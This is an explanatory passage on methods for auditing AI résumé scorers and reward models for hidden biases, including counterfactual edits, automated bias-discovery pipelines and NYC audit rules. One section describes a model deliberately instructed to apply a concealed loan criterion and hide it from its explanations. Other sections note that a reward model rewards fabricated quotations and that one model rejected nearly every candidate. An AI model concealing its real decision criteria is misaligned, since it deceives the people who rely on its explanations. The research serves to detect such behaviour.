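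The researchers therefore ran a correspondence experiment, which compares responses to applications that differ only in signs of group membership, as Rivera and Tilcsik had done with law firms. Each application had eight versions, one for each combination of four races and two genders. The researchers changed names, titles and pronouns, assigned each version one of three similar Texas universities, and removed conflicting details such as a reference to a husband. They also asked the models to state each applicant's race and gender, and the answers mostly matched the intended ones. Without this check, a finding of no effect could mean that the models had missed the signals.

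All eight models in this version of the study were prompted scorers. They rated women moderately higher than men, and generally rated Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants higher than White ones. The Wharton summary, which covers 11 models, describes the differences as "often just a few percentage points". The pattern held for GPT-3.5 when the researchers reworded the prompt, left out the interviews, or replaced the district's name with that of a mostly White district in West Virginia. *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities* (2025), the published version, suggests that the differences come from training meant to correct bias.

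The paired test was more precise because each applicant served as their own comparison. The intervals also took into account that eight versions of one application are not eight independent applicants.

But the test covers only the details the researchers changed. When they removed names, pronouns and other obvious signs of race and gender from the real applications, the adverse impact ratios barely changed, and the models could still predict both accurately from what remained.

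### Varying many attributes at once

Testing features one at a time is slow and can miss effects that depend on a combination of features. A factorial design creates every combination of a chosen set of attributes. In a set of résumés built this way, rowers and non-rowers have equally good evidence, so the difference between their average scores is the average effect of rowing.

Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring*, used this design with data from an online freelance marketplace. They generated 10,800 software developer profiles and paired each with 16 project descriptions, making 172,800 combinations. Gemini 2.0 Flash, a prompted scorer, rated each combination three times on a 10-point scale. They then used a regression to estimate how much changing each attribute of a strong candidate changed the score.

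| Change to the strong candidate's profile | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Too little experience | −2.25 |
| No history on the platform | −1.2 |
| Skills far from those required | −0.7 |
| Wants remote work when the job is on site | −0.5 |
| Bachelor's degree instead of a master's | −0.06 |
| Woman's name instead of a man's | +0.002 |
| Arabic man's name instead of a European man's | +0.001 |

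The last two effects were not statistically significant. A table like this lets readers compare the effect of an irrelevant feature with the effects of the qualifications. With this scorer, a hobby that added 0.7 points would cancel out a serious mismatch in skills, but an effect of 0.002 points would hardly ever matter.

The model also deducted 0.3 to 0.6 points when a freelancer's daily rate differed from the client's budget, even when the freelancer charged less. Some of its explanations described a low rate as a sign of inexperience, although the profile stated the freelancer's experience.

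The design can also estimate interactions, in which the effect of one attribute depends on another:

interaction = (effect of rowing for men) − (effect of rowing for women).

This catches effects that cancel out in an average. Hoffmann and colleagues found that an Arabic name lowered an otherwise ideal candidate's score by 0.026 points, while the penalty for too little experience was 0.071 points smaller for candidates with Arabic names. They conclude that the model applies "fundamentally different evaluation criteria" to different groups. That seems too strong, since the 0.071-point difference is only about 3% of the experience penalty.

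Demographic details had more influence when the model ranked profiles side by side than when it scored them separately. An auditor should therefore test a scorer in the same way that the employer uses it.

Each yes/no feature doubles the number of combinations, so testing every combination of 50 hobbies would require more than a quadrillion versions of each résumé. It is more practical to give each résumé two or three hobbies at random and estimate all 50 effects from the same set of scores. Factorial designs can also produce unrealistic profiles, which a scorer may treat differently from ordinary ones.

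### When a language model makes the edit

A program can insert the word "rowing", but it can't easily change a feature that runs through a whole text, such as a modest tone. Researchers usually ask a language model to rewrite the text with or without such a feature, but the model tends to change other things too.

Reber and colleagues demonstrated the problem using fine-tuned reward models. They took film reviews that began with a vowel and added typos to some words. They then told GPT-4o to rewrite each review to begin with a consonant and to change nothing else. The first letter should not affect the score. However, GPT-4o also corrected the typos, and one review's score rose from −7.6 to −5.6, which makes it look as if starting with a vowel lowers the score by 2 points.

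Their correction is to rewrite the text a second time, restoring the original feature, and compare the two rewrites. When GPT-4o made the review begin with a vowel again, it still scored −5.6. Both rewrites were free of typos, so the estimated effect of the vowel was zero. For a text x that has the feature, the calculation is

effect = s(x rewritten without the feature, then with it) − s(x rewritten without the feature).

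For a text that lacks the feature, the rewriter adds it and then removes it, and the estimate is again the score with the feature minus the score without it. As the researchers put typos in more of the words, the estimates from one rewrite and from comparing averages moved further from zero, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed close to zero. Rewriting 25,000 reviews twice cost about $60.

The method is guaranteed to work only under two assumptions. The rewriter's unintended changes must not depend on whether it is adding or removing the feature, and their effect on the score must add to the feature's own effect without interacting with it. A hobby could easily break the first assumption. For example, a rewriter that adds rowing might also add a sentence about teamwork, then delete both when it removes the hobby. The estimated effect of rowing would then include the effect of the teamwork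 sentence. When the feature is a single line, inserting fixed text is safer.

On public reward models, comparing averages gave a much larger estimate of length's effect on scores than the double rewrites did. Much of the apparent preference for long answers may therefore come from other differences between long and short answers. Fein and colleagues' results on padded answers also suggest this.

### Tests with a known right answer

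A paired test shows whether a hobby changes the score, but not whether the scorer recognises qualifications well. Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested both in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, using pairs of résumés constructed so that the right answer was known.

They had language models write résumés that met exactly the requirements stated in real job advertisements. They then made weaker candidates by removing one to three required qualifications, and stronger ones by adding one to three preferred qualifications. A valid scorer should always choose the candidate who has everything the other has and more. They call the share of pairs a scorer gets right its criterion validity.

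They also made pairs of equally qualified candidates by rewording a résumé and adding different signs of race and gender to the two copies. A valid scorer should choose neither candidate, and its discriminant validity is the share of pairs on which it does so. The table gives both figures for six of the nine models, all prompted scorers, on software engineering jobs.

| Model | Chose the better candidate | Declined to choose between equals |
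|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74% | 18% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 72% | 96% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 96% | 37% |
| GPT-4o mini | 80% | 72% |
| GPT-5 | 94% | 98% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97% | 95% |

The two columns have to be read together. A scorer that never chose anybody would get 100% in the second column. Llama 3.3 70B did well there partly because it often declined to choose even when one candidate was better, while Gemma 3 12B usually picked a winner when there was no reason to.

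The first column averages over easy and hard pairs. When the candidates differed by one qualification, Claude Sonnet 4 chose correctly 87% of the time on résumés written by Claude and 93% on those written by Gemini. With three differences, it reached 99% on both. On real résumés from Reddit, the models' criterion validity fell by 9 percentage points on average. All nine models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

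A low figure in the second column could reflect wording rather than race or gender, because the two résumés also differed in wording. A placebo test using pairs that differ only in wording would measure that effect. Differences in how often the models chose each group are better evidence that race or gender influenced the choice. Several models chose White men least often, though GPT-5 showed almost no difference between groups.

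Castleman and colleagues list unrelated hobbies among the attributes that should not affect hiring, but they varied only names, awards and affiliations that signal race or gender. A tester could easily extend their method to hobbies by giving one candidate an extra required skill and the other a line about rowing. If the scorer prefers the rower, the hobby has outweighed a qualification. An employer would understand that result more easily than a difference of 0.7 points.

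### Auditing one decision at a time

A rejected applicant may want to know whether a hobby changed their own result. An auditor can check this by running the same comparison on that application alone, because an average across hundreds of résumés doesn't show the effect on any one of them.

Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, proposes a method for doing this. The auditor lists the protected attributes and their known proxies, sets them all to the values of the advantaged group, and scores the applicant again. The shift is

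Δ(x) = s(x) − s(x with the listed features reset).

The method flags any decision that changes as a result. In one example, resetting sex, race and age group would have raised a rejected person's score from 28.1 to 66.3, enough to pass.

Barach tested the method on simple statistical models trained on tables of census and criminal-justice data, not on language models that read text. In the census data, resetting the features changed 8.0% of decisions, and 0.9% were rejections that became passes. Barach counts the applicants in this second group as harmed, and reports that reviewing the 5% of decisions with the largest shifts would find 55% of them, compared with 6% if reviewers picked people by group membership. Because the test itself defines who was harmed, it already identifies all of these applicants, and the comparison does not show that the method finds unfairness by any independent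 standard.

With text, small edits in general can also change the score. If removing rowing lowers one applicant's score by 4 points, the auditor needs to know how far other small edits would move it. Suppose 20 placebo edits to the same résumé change the score by between −3 and +3 points. If the scorer treated removing rowing like any of those placebos, it would produce the largest change only about once in 21 tries. This suggests that rowing affects this applicant's score, but it would be weak evidence if the auditor had found it by searching through many applicants or hobbies.

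Barach acknowledges that the method misses any proxy that isn't on the auditor's list. Correcting every flagged decision in the census data raised women's selection rate from 8% of men's to only 45%. The corrected decisions still depended on education and working hours, which differ between men and women but which the method treats as legitimate qualifications. On a résumé, an auditor might delete "rowing" and leave "won the Boston regatta" or the name of an expensive school. If those details also raise the score, deleting "rowing" may barely change it, and the hobby will seem not to have helped the applicant.

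## How do you find a feature that nobody thought to test?

A paired test can only measure a feature that an auditor has named. Amazon's engineers could edit their programs to ignore only the terms they knew about. Auditors can't test every possible feature. A 400-word résumé contains about 80,000 pairs of words, before counting features such as tone or layout, and each feature would need a few hundred counterfactual pairs.

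Three pipelines published in 2026 use a language model, called the proposer, to suggest features, and then test its suggestions.

### Guessing from the texts alone

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, built a pipeline that needs a collection of texts and query access to the scorer, but no ratings. They applied it to seven prompted scorers, all models from 2025, and three yes/no decisions: whether to interview a candidate for a software job (1,336 résumés), approve a loan (2,500 applications) or admit a student to university (1,500 applications). The models explained their reasoning before each decision.

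1. A clustering algorithm sorts the texts into 10 groups by meaning, and the pipeline takes three texts from each.
2. The proposer, OpenAI's o3, reads these 30 texts and suggests features that might sway a biased person. It never sees the scorer's decisions. For each feature, it writes one instruction for adding it to a text and another for removing it.
3. Another language model follows the instructions to make counterfactual pairs. A third rates up to 100 pairs on whether anything else of importance changed, and the pipeline drops the feature if fewer than 75% are acceptable.
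4. The pipeline also drops any feature that the scorer cites as a reason in more than 30% of its explanations for the original texts.
5. The scorer judges both versions of 200 texts. The pipeline checks the explanations again, this time only for discordant pairs, and applies McNemar's test to the features that remain.
6. The sample doubles, and step 5 repeats until the feature passes the test, has less than a 1% chance of ever passing, or runs out of texts.

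Checking the results several times gives chance more opportunities to produce a false positive, so the threshold starts out very strict. With k features, the Bonferroni correction sets the final threshold at α′ = 0.05/k. When the pipeline has used a share t of the texts, the p-value has to be below

α(t) = 2(1 − Φ(z/√t)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and z is the cutoff that corresponds to α′. With 80 features, the p-value has to be below about 0.0000013 halfway through and 0.000625 at the end. Stopping early saved about a third of the total cost.

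For hiring, the proposer suggested 260 features. Three were duplicates and 167 failed the check on the edits, which left 90 to test.

Across the three tasks, the pipeline reported 52 biases, counting each feature-model pair separately. Of these, 46 concerned sex, race, ethnicity or religion, which auditors already test, and all 46 favored women or minorities. The effects in hiring were roughly 3 to 5 percentage points.

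The other six are a better test of whether the pipeline can find something unexpected. QwQ-32B, an open model from Alibaba, accepted candidates 4.0 points more often when their résumés mentioned Spanish, although the job did not call for it. Three models approved more loans when the application was in good English, by 2.1 to 4.8 points, and two of these also approved more when the tone was formal, by 3.3 and 4.4 points.

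The paper's confidence intervals make these results look less certain than they are, because the formula behind them is meant for two separate groups and ignores the pairing. Of the 52 intervals, 17 include zero. The interval for Spanish runs from 0.3 to 7.7 points, but the p-value for Spanish, 0.0000006, implies an interval of about 2.4 to 5.6 points.

The reason Spanish helped is harder to identify. The researchers tested Spanish, French, German and Mandarin on four other models, with 200 résumés each. Spanish raised acceptance by 3.5 to 5.0 points, while French and German had little effect. They take this as a sign that the models respond partly to ethnicity or culture. The models may also favor Spanish because it is more useful than German to an American employer. None of these effects was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, and Gemma 3 12B's 5.0-point effect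 shrank to between 0.7 and 2.6 points in a separate check on all 1,336 résumés.

### What the pipeline misses

That separate check covered nine features from the hiring task. The researchers generated new edits three times and measured the effects on Gemma 3 12B, without filters or early stopping. The four features that the pipeline had flagged raised acceptance by 1.6 points on average. The five it had not flagged, which included willingness to relocate and a professional-looking email address, raised it by 2.0 points. A feature's absence from the pipeline's list is therefore poor evidence that it has no effect. All nine average effects were positive, so they may partly reflect whatever else the edits added. A placebo edit could have tested for this.

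Arcuschin and colleagues also tested the pipeline on biases they had planted. They instructed Gemma 3 27B to decide loans by a particular criterion and to conceal that criterion when explaining its decisions. The pipeline found 34 of 40 such biases and missed the other six because it wrongly concluded that the model had mentioned them. Real shortcuts are harder to find, because the instruction told the model to always approve applicants who met the criterion, which is a far stronger effect than 4 points. The criteria also came from the proposer's own suggestions, so the test could not show what the proposer fails to think of.

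The filter for cited reasons removes some of the largest effects. An address in the employer's city raised acceptance by 20 points compared with one in a distant country, and a statement about taking online courses raised it by 18 points compared with removing signs of a willingness to learn. The pipeline reported neither, because the model always mentioned them in its explanations. This suits the researchers, who wanted to find influences that a reader of those explanations would miss. An employer would probably want to know that rowing raises scores even if the scorer's explanations cite it as a strength. Whether a model's stated reasons can be trusted is a separate question.

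Many fine-tuned scorers return only a number, so this filter would have no text to work on. The pipeline would then list every feature with a detectable effect, including relevant ones such as work experience, and somebody would have to pick out the irrelevant ones.

### Guessing from high and low scores

A proposer has more evidence to work from if it can see which texts score well. *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026) used this approach on Skywork-V2-8B, a fine-tuned reward model that led the RewardBench2 ranking at the time.

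They wrote 20 topics, such as requests for how-to guides or political opinions, and had language models generate user questions about each. Six open models answered the questions, and the reward model scored the answers. The proposer saw several answers to the same question, ranked by score, and listed features more common at one end of the ranking. The researchers had reversed the scores, so the answers the reward model favored were presented to the proposer as bad ones, which encouraged it to look for faults in them.

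For each proposed feature A, another model edits answers to add it. The pipeline then computes R(A), the average effect of A on the reward, and J(A), the share of pairs in which a judge prefers the answer with A, counting ties as half.

The judge is Claude Sonnet 4.5, prompted to stand in for human readers. A feature counts as a bias if R(A) is above 0 and J(A) is below 0.5, that is, if the reward model favors it and the judge doesn't. This pipeline therefore uses the judge's preferences as a rough guide to which features ought not to matter, whereas Arcuschin and colleagues leave that decision to the user.

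The search is modelled on evolution. It starts with 64 features for each topic. Each round discards features with a low R or a high J, keeps those with the best combination of the two, and asks a language model for four variations on each feature kept. By the fifth round, the search has tried 320 features. The features that remain at the end must then pass the same test on new questions, with three different models making the edits.

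After a manual check removed duplicates and harmless features, 17 candidates remained, from 7 of the 20 topics. On a final set of unseen questions, 10 of the 17 had statistically significant effects on both the reward model and the judge.

The strangest finding was that the reward model preferred answers with three spaces between words. The table shows the steps of the search that led to it, for the topic of political opinions.

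| Round | Feature | R | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Minor spelling or typing errors | −0.40 | 0.06 |
| 1 | Repeated or doubled words | −0.76 | 0.00 |
| 2 | Wider gaps between words | +0.91 | 0.22 |
| 3 | Three spaces after every word | +0.41 | 0.03 |

The discovery began by chance, when one of the sampled answers contained a typo. The reward model gave typos and doubled words lower scores, but the search kept both long enough to reach triple spaces, which raised the score. Few auditors would have thought to test them. The effect appeared in most of the conversational topics, though not in all.

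For questions about plausible events that never happened, the pipeline also found that the reward model favoured answers with a made-up quotation from a named official. Wang and colleagues suspected a broader problem and tested invented details of any kind. These raised the reward by an average of 2.52 points, give or take 0.51, but the judge preferred the answers with invented details in only 15.6% of pairs. The feature that a pipeline names may be a special case of a broader feature that moves the score, so an auditor who finds that a scorer rewards rowing should also test sailing and skiing.

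The reward model might favor some of the other candidates simply because it prefers almost any extra sentence to none. In the examples the researchers print, many of the original answers are bare refusals such as "I can't help with that," and the edit adds a sentence. Adding a placebo sentence that lacked the feature would have tested this explanation.

The researchers estimated what the proposer misses by altering a reward model's scores to favor or penalize three features: an opening such as "Sure", section headers, and bulleted or numbered lists. The proposer suggested the right feature even when random noise in the scores nearly hid the effect, which implies that it was not relying much on the scores. It may simply have listed things that are easy to notice in chatbots' answers. How common the feature was mattered much more than the noise. The proposer did best when a good share of the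 answers had the feature and a good share lacked it, and it could not suggest a feature that appeared in none of them.

### Starting from the training data

An employer who still has the fine-tuning data can search it for correlations and then check which ones the scorer uses. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automates both steps. Its main test used two small language models, BERT and RoBERTa, fine-tuned on MNLI. MNLI is a collection of sentence pairs with the same three labels as SNLI (follows, contradicts or neither).

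The proposer, GPT-4o, reads batches of training examples without their labels and suggests superficial cues, such as the second sentence containing "never" or "not". For each cue, it also writes a line of code that returns true or false for any text. Running this code on thousands of examples takes almost no compute. The proposer suggested 625 cues from 5,000 examples, and 172 remained after the pipeline removed duplicates and cues with faulty code. The pipeline then split the examples into 70% and 30%, looked for cues that were associated with a label in both parts, and kept the top 10.

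The next step screens for cues that the model seems to rely on. It uses the examples where the cue points to one label, y, but the true label is different:

r_present = P(model predicts y | cue present, true label is not y).

The pipeline compares how often the model predicts y when the cue is present (r_present) with how often it predicts y when the cue is absent (r_absent). If r_present is significantly higher, the cue may be misleading the model.

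In the rowing example, whether the screen works depends on the cutoff. Of every 1,000 applicants, 500 are not competent, of whom 50 row and 450 do not. With a cutoff of 80, the scorer passes 10 of the 50 rowers (20%) and none of the 450 others, so the screen detects the effect of rowing. With a cutoff of 50, the scorer passes 10 of the 50 rowers and 90 of the 450 others. Both rates are 20%, so the screen finds nothing, even though rowing adds at least 17 points to every applicant's score.

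Texts with the cue may also differ in other ways, so the pipeline uses GPT-4o to remove the cue from a text without changing the correct label. The code checks that the cue is gone, and another language model checks that the label is still correct. A cue counts as a shortcut if removing it lowers the model's probability for the associated label by more than 3 percentage points on average, with a p-value below 0.01.

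All 10 cues passed the screen for both models, but the edits confirmed only nine for BERT and six for RoBERTa. Word overlap had the largest effect. When the two sentences shared more than two words, removing the overlap lowered the probability of "follows" by 15 points.

The cue with the strongest correlation, "always" or "every" in one sentence and "never" or "no" in the other, failed the test for both models. Pairs with this cue had ten times the odds of being contradictions. Ravuru and Srivastava cite the failure as evidence that a model does not necessarily use a strong correlation in its data. That is true in general, but this cue is weak evidence for it. Removing the cue lowered the probability by 7.4 points on average, more than removing some of the confirmed cues did. The drop was not statistically significant because the test had only 27 pairs.

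The pipeline also found identity-word cues in fine-tuned toxicity scorers. Its cues mention six of the eight demographic groups covered by the dataset's annotations, which it did not use. A simpler method, which ranked single words by their association with toxic comments, listed insults but none of the groups. But the confirmed cue with the largest effect was the presence of words such as "idiot" and "stupid", which should affect a toxicity score.

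Finally, Ravuru and Srivastava ran only the first half of the pipeline on RewardBench2, treating each pair of answers as a preference to predict. They found many correlations; in the safety section, for example, an apologetic refusal almost perfectly predicted one label. They tested no reward model, so these results describe only the dataset.

In the part that tests precise instruction-following, none of the 95 proposed cues was significantly associated with the preferred answer. Perhaps no superficial cue predicts it there. Or there may be a cue that the proposer never suggested, that was too rare to reach significance, or that is hard to express in a line of code, such as a condescending tone.

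### What limits the search

All three are output-based audits, but they need different things.

| | Arcuschin and colleagues | Wang and colleagues | Ravuru and Srivastava |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scorers tested | Prompted | Fine-tuned reward model | Fine-tuned classifiers |
| What the proposer sees | 30 texts | Answers ranked by score | Training texts without labels |
| Ratings or labels | Not needed | Not needed | Needed |
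| Output needed from the scorer | Decisions and explanations | Scores | Probabilities |
| Who decides what is irrelevant | The user | A judge model, then a person | The user |

None of these methods can find a feature that the proposer never suggests, and suggestions vary from run to run. When Arcuschin and colleagues repeated the search on loans five times with Gemma 3 12B, they found a preference for women every time, for formal writing four times, and for minority applicants only twice. Newer proposers may suggest better features than o3 and GPT-4o.

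A proposer can also learn from feedback. In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained one to explain why a fine-tuned reward model prefers one answer to another. They tested each explanation by adding the proposed behaviour to the losing answer and removing it from the winning one, then trained the proposer to favour explanations that passed both tests. For one reward model, the trained proposer's pass rate was 48%, compared with 36% for GPT-4o.

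Suggesting more features would cost very little, but testing them would cost much more. Arcuschin and colleagues spent $5,043 on all three tasks and seven models, and only $1.19 of that went on the proposer. About 70% paid for the scorers to judge the edited texts, and about 25% paid for the edits. Testing 800 features instead of 80 would raise the total cost about thirteenfold, because there would be ten times as many features and each would need about 30% more pairs to meet a stricter threshold. UNMASK costs less than $10 a run because it uses code and statistics to discard most cues before making any edits.

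The quality of the edits is harder to improve by spending more. Arcuschin and colleagues could not test résumé length, because the editing model added achievements when it lengthened a résumé and deleted them when it shortened one. They also could not isolate a school's prestige, because the model tended to replace a bachelor's degree from Harvard with a lower degree from a community college. The pipeline correctly rejected these edits, but this left it with no results for either feature.

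### What would it take to find a hobby?

None of the pipelines reported a hobby, and only Arcuschin and colleagues searched résumés. They instructed the proposer to suggest general categories and avoid specific values, so it might suggest "sporting interests" but not "rowing". If rowing raises the score and softball lowers it, the effect of the category could be close to zero. The sample is also small. If one résumé in 80 mentions rowing, a random sample of 30 has only about a 31% chance of including one that does. The proposer would need to read many more résumés and be allowed to name particular hobbies, though editing the résumés would be easy because a hobby fits on one line.

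The approach of Wang and colleagues would suit a fine-tuned résumé scorer that returns only a number. It would still have trouble with uncommon features, because their proposer did poorly with them. An auditor could help by choosing a sample in which most résumés list hobbies. The search for variations might then move from "mentions a team sport" to "mentions rowing", much as it moved from typos to triple spaces. The approach would also need a judge that ignores hobbies when comparing candidates, and many language models may not ignore them.

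For UNMASK, a hobby is almost the ideal cue, because a line of code can check for the word "rowing". But the method needs the training résumés and their ratings, which an outside auditor will rarely have. Rare hobbies would also fail the statistical tests. In the earlier example of a hobby on six of 480 résumés, all with high ratings, the p-value of about 0.03 would not be significant after correcting for dozens of cues, yet the scorer might still have learned to reward the hobby from those six résumés. It would be safer to use the correlations to decide which hobbies to test first than to rule hobbies out. The edits need care too, since a model told to remove "rowing" without changing anything important might write "crew" instead.

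An auditor who already suspects hobbies in general doesn't need a proposer. A program could extract every hobby from a large set of résumés and insert each one into the same 200 résumés. With 200 hobbies, the auditor would have 40,000 texts to score, plus the placebo versions. If the differences within pairs have a standard deviation of 4.7 points, as in the earlier example, this would detect an effect of 1.5 points about 80% of the time, even after a Bonferroni correction for 200 tests. The same method works for schools, towns or any other category that someone can list, but it would not have found the triple spaces.

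## What can tests of outputs miss?

An auditor could test 200 hobbies one at a time, find no effect, and pass a scorer that does depend on hobbies. The scorer might respond to hobbies only in combination with other features, on a small share of résumés, or in a setting the auditor didn't try. Averaging over many jobs can also hide an effect. Even if a feature has no effect on today's decisions, the model may hold information about it that could affect them after the prompt or weights change.

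### Combinations of features

Suppose a scorer deducts 10 points from résumés that mention both rowing and military service, but ignores either one alone. If two of an auditor's 200 résumés mention military service, adding rowing to all 200 lowers the average score by 0.1 points. The margin of error is about 0.7 points with the same noise as in the earlier examples, so the auditor would not detect the effect.

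The auditor could test combinations directly, but 200 features make 19,900 pairs and more than 1.3 million triples. Each test is also noisier, because an interaction depends on four scores (with both features, with each alone and with neither) instead of two. If the noise in the four scores is independent, the interaction has a standard deviation of 6.6 points, compared with 4.7 for a simple paired difference. Detecting an interaction of 1.5 points 80% of the time, after a Bonferroni correction for 19,900 tests, would take about 600 résumés for each pair of features. That comes to roughly 12 million texts, whereas testing the 200 hobbies singly took 40,000.

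Adding features at random works well for measuring single effects but doesn't help much with the effects of pairs. If each résumé gets three of the 200 features, any particular pair appears on about one résumé in 6,600. A set of 40,000 résumés would contain it about six times.

An auditor has to choose which combinations of features to test, and that choice depends on somebody suspecting that a combination matters. Hobby and sex would be a sensible start, because the elite details in Rivera and Tilcsik's applications to law firms seemed to help only the men.

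### Rare effects

Suppose adding rowing changes the decision on a fraction p of résumés. If the auditor tests n résumés chosen at random, the chance of seeing no changes at all is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 gives the highest rate that is still compatible with seeing none, at 95% confidence:

p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

By the statistical rule of three, the true rate could still be as high as 1.5% after 200 pairs with no changed decisions. For a feature that every résumé has, such as its layout, that rate would change the decision for 1,500 people in a pool of 100,000. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 pairs.

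Even 3,000 pairs is optimistic, because it assumes that nothing else changes the decisions. If small edits of any kind change 2% of decisions, equally often in each direction, a test would need about 165,000 pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting one extra rejection per 1,000 pairs.

Average scores can reveal a small effect that changes few decisions, but they can't reveal a dependence confined to a few résumés, such as the one involving rowing and military service. The rule of three is valid only if the tested résumés are a random sample of those the scorer will handle, so its bound may not hold for next year's applicants.

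### The same model in another setting

A scorer can pass a test in one setting and fail in another that differs only in the instructions around the résumé. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found this with prompted scorers that decided whether to interview candidates. The researchers changed only the name on each résumé to suggest a different race or sex. Every prompt included one of four warnings against discrimination.

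With a short, generic prompt, the four open models the researchers tested had racial gaps in interview rates of less than about 2 percentage points. The researchers then added a company's name and location, and a description of its culture from its public careers page. With Meta's details, the gap for Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 points to 11, in favour of Black candidates. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points.

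The effect depended on the combination of instructions in the prompt. When the researchers asked those three models to reason before answering, the gap disappeared. When they also told the models to accept only the top 10% of candidates, it returned. They used Claude 3.5 Sonnet for this test because Claude 4 Sonnet rejected nearly everyone. The largest gap was 12 points when averaged over the four warnings, and it reached 15 with particular warnings.

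Every gap favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men. Phrases in Meta's description about welcoming people from all backgrounds might have prompted this preference, but removing them made little difference.

One of their tests used a detail similar to a hobby. They removed the names and added a line saying that the candidate was an active member of a college's alumni tech network. The colleges were either historically Black (Howard and Morehouse) or mostly White (Georgetown and Emory). In the Meta setting, open models favoured candidates from the historically Black colleges. The colleges also differ in other ways, such as prestige, but the added line still changed who got an interview.

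The same preference can produce a larger gap in interview rates when more candidates are borderline. Suppose a name always lowers the log-odds of an interview by 0.4. This reduces a candidate's chance of an interview by about 2 percentage points if it would otherwise be 95%, and by about 10 if it would otherwise be 50%. Part of the difference between settings could therefore come from how many candidates were borderline, though applicants who lose an interview would be no better off. An auditor who recorded log-odds could check this explanation.

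Karvonen and Marks acknowledge that their prompts still lacked detailed job descriptions, so real hiring could produce other effects or suppress the ones they found. An auditor of a fine-tuned scorer can avoid part of this problem by testing it with the exact prompt it runs with, since that prompt is usually fixed. After the audit, the texts it scores change more often than the prompt does. The employer may start using the scorer for a new kind of job or in another country, or applicants may switch to a different résumé template.

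### Averages over many jobs

The clearest case of an average hiding a problem comes from Pymetrics, a hiring company whose system scores gameplay rather than text. Applicants play short online games that measure traits such as willingness to take risks. For each client, Pymetrics trains a classifier to distinguish the gameplay of at least 50 current employees from random profiles in its database. The résumé screeners that Schellmann described learned from successful employees in a similar way.

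Pymetrics had published an analysis of its own results that found no racial disparity large enough to prompt scrutiny under American employment law. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analyzes the company's records of about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers. With all the applications pooled, it also found no disparity that large. The system recommended 58.3% of White applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.90, above the four-fifths threshold.

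They then calculated the ratio for each position. Of the 772 positions with enough data on Black applicants, 17.6% had a ratio below 0.8 and a statistically significant difference. Testing hundreds of positions will produce some of these by chance, and correcting for this reduced the share to 10.6%. Those positions received 25.9% of all applications from Black applicants. If the system had recommended Black applicants there at the same rate as the most favoured group, it would have recommended another 11,513 of their applications. For Asian applicants, the corrected share of positions was 5.3%.

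In Smith's interview *Algorithmic Monoculture in Hiring* (2026), Bana, one of the researchers, explains that the average can look balanced if a model selects too many of one group for warehouse jobs and too few for finance jobs. This may explain only part of the masking, because White applicants fell below the threshold at just 0.5% of positions. Many positions with small gaps could also have lowered the average gap, hiding the large gaps at other positions.

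Pooling can even hide a disparity that is the same in every job. Suppose one job passes 80% of White applicants and 60% of Black applicants, and another passes 40% and 30%. The ratio is 0.75 in both, below the threshold. If White applicants split evenly between the jobs but 80% of Black applicants apply to the first, the pooled pass rates are 60% and 54%. The pooled ratio rises to 0.90 because a larger share of Black applicants applied to the job with the higher pass rates.

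The re-analysis also has gaps. About 62% of applicants did not report belonging to any of the four racial groups it covers, and the researchers had no independent measure of who would have done the job well. Bana says they have no causal evidence. She guesses that behaviour in the games acts as a proxy for race, but the ratios can't show which behaviour. Pymetrics' owner, Harver, did not respond when Lichtenberg (2026) asked for comment for the Fortune article *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’*.

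A paired test on text has the same weakness if the auditor pools jobs, because a hobby's effects in different jobs can cancel out. The Singapore experiment suggests this could happen, since the candidates who did best in most occupations did much less well in mostly female ones.

### What New York City makes employers compute

The audits employers must carry out are usually less informative than a paired test. New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* covers automated tools that substantially assist or replace human judgment in hiring and promotion. Employers may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. They must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool in advance.

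The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023) sets out the minimum calculation. The auditor works out a rate for each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two. The rate is the share of people selected or, if the tool gives scores, the share who score above the median. The auditor then divides each rate by the highest rate. "Impact ratio" is the law's term for the result, which is essentially the adverse impact ratio.

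Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) point out in *Auditing the Audits* that the law sets no minimum ratio. It also does not require the employer to act on a low one, although other discrimination laws still apply.

A ratio of this kind can't show which feature produced it. In the rowing example with a cut-off of 80, nobody passes without rowing, but if women make up half of the applicants and half of the 130 who pass, the ratio is 1 and the audit shows no problem. If 12% of men and 6% of women pass, the employer would publish a ratio of 0.5 whether the scorer was rewarding a sport that more of the men play or fewer of the women held a licence that the job requires.

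An audit that follows the median rule can also miss a disparity created by the employer's own cut-off. Suppose the 1,000 applicants in the rowing example are 500 men and 500 women, and 250 of each have good evidence. The 500 applicants with good evidence are the ones who score above the median, so men and women do so at the same rate and the ratio is 1. Suppose also that 100 of the 130 rowers with good evidence are men. At a cut-off of 80, only those 130 rowers pass. That is 20% of the men and 6% of the women, a ratio of 0.3, which the published audit would not show.

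The law's scope is also narrow. *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of how employers responded to it, calls the law's audits "disparate impact audits" because they measure only one kind of bias, by race and gender. They would miss the effect of a hobby that indicates social class, or nothing at all, unless that hobby was also more common in some of those groups than in others.

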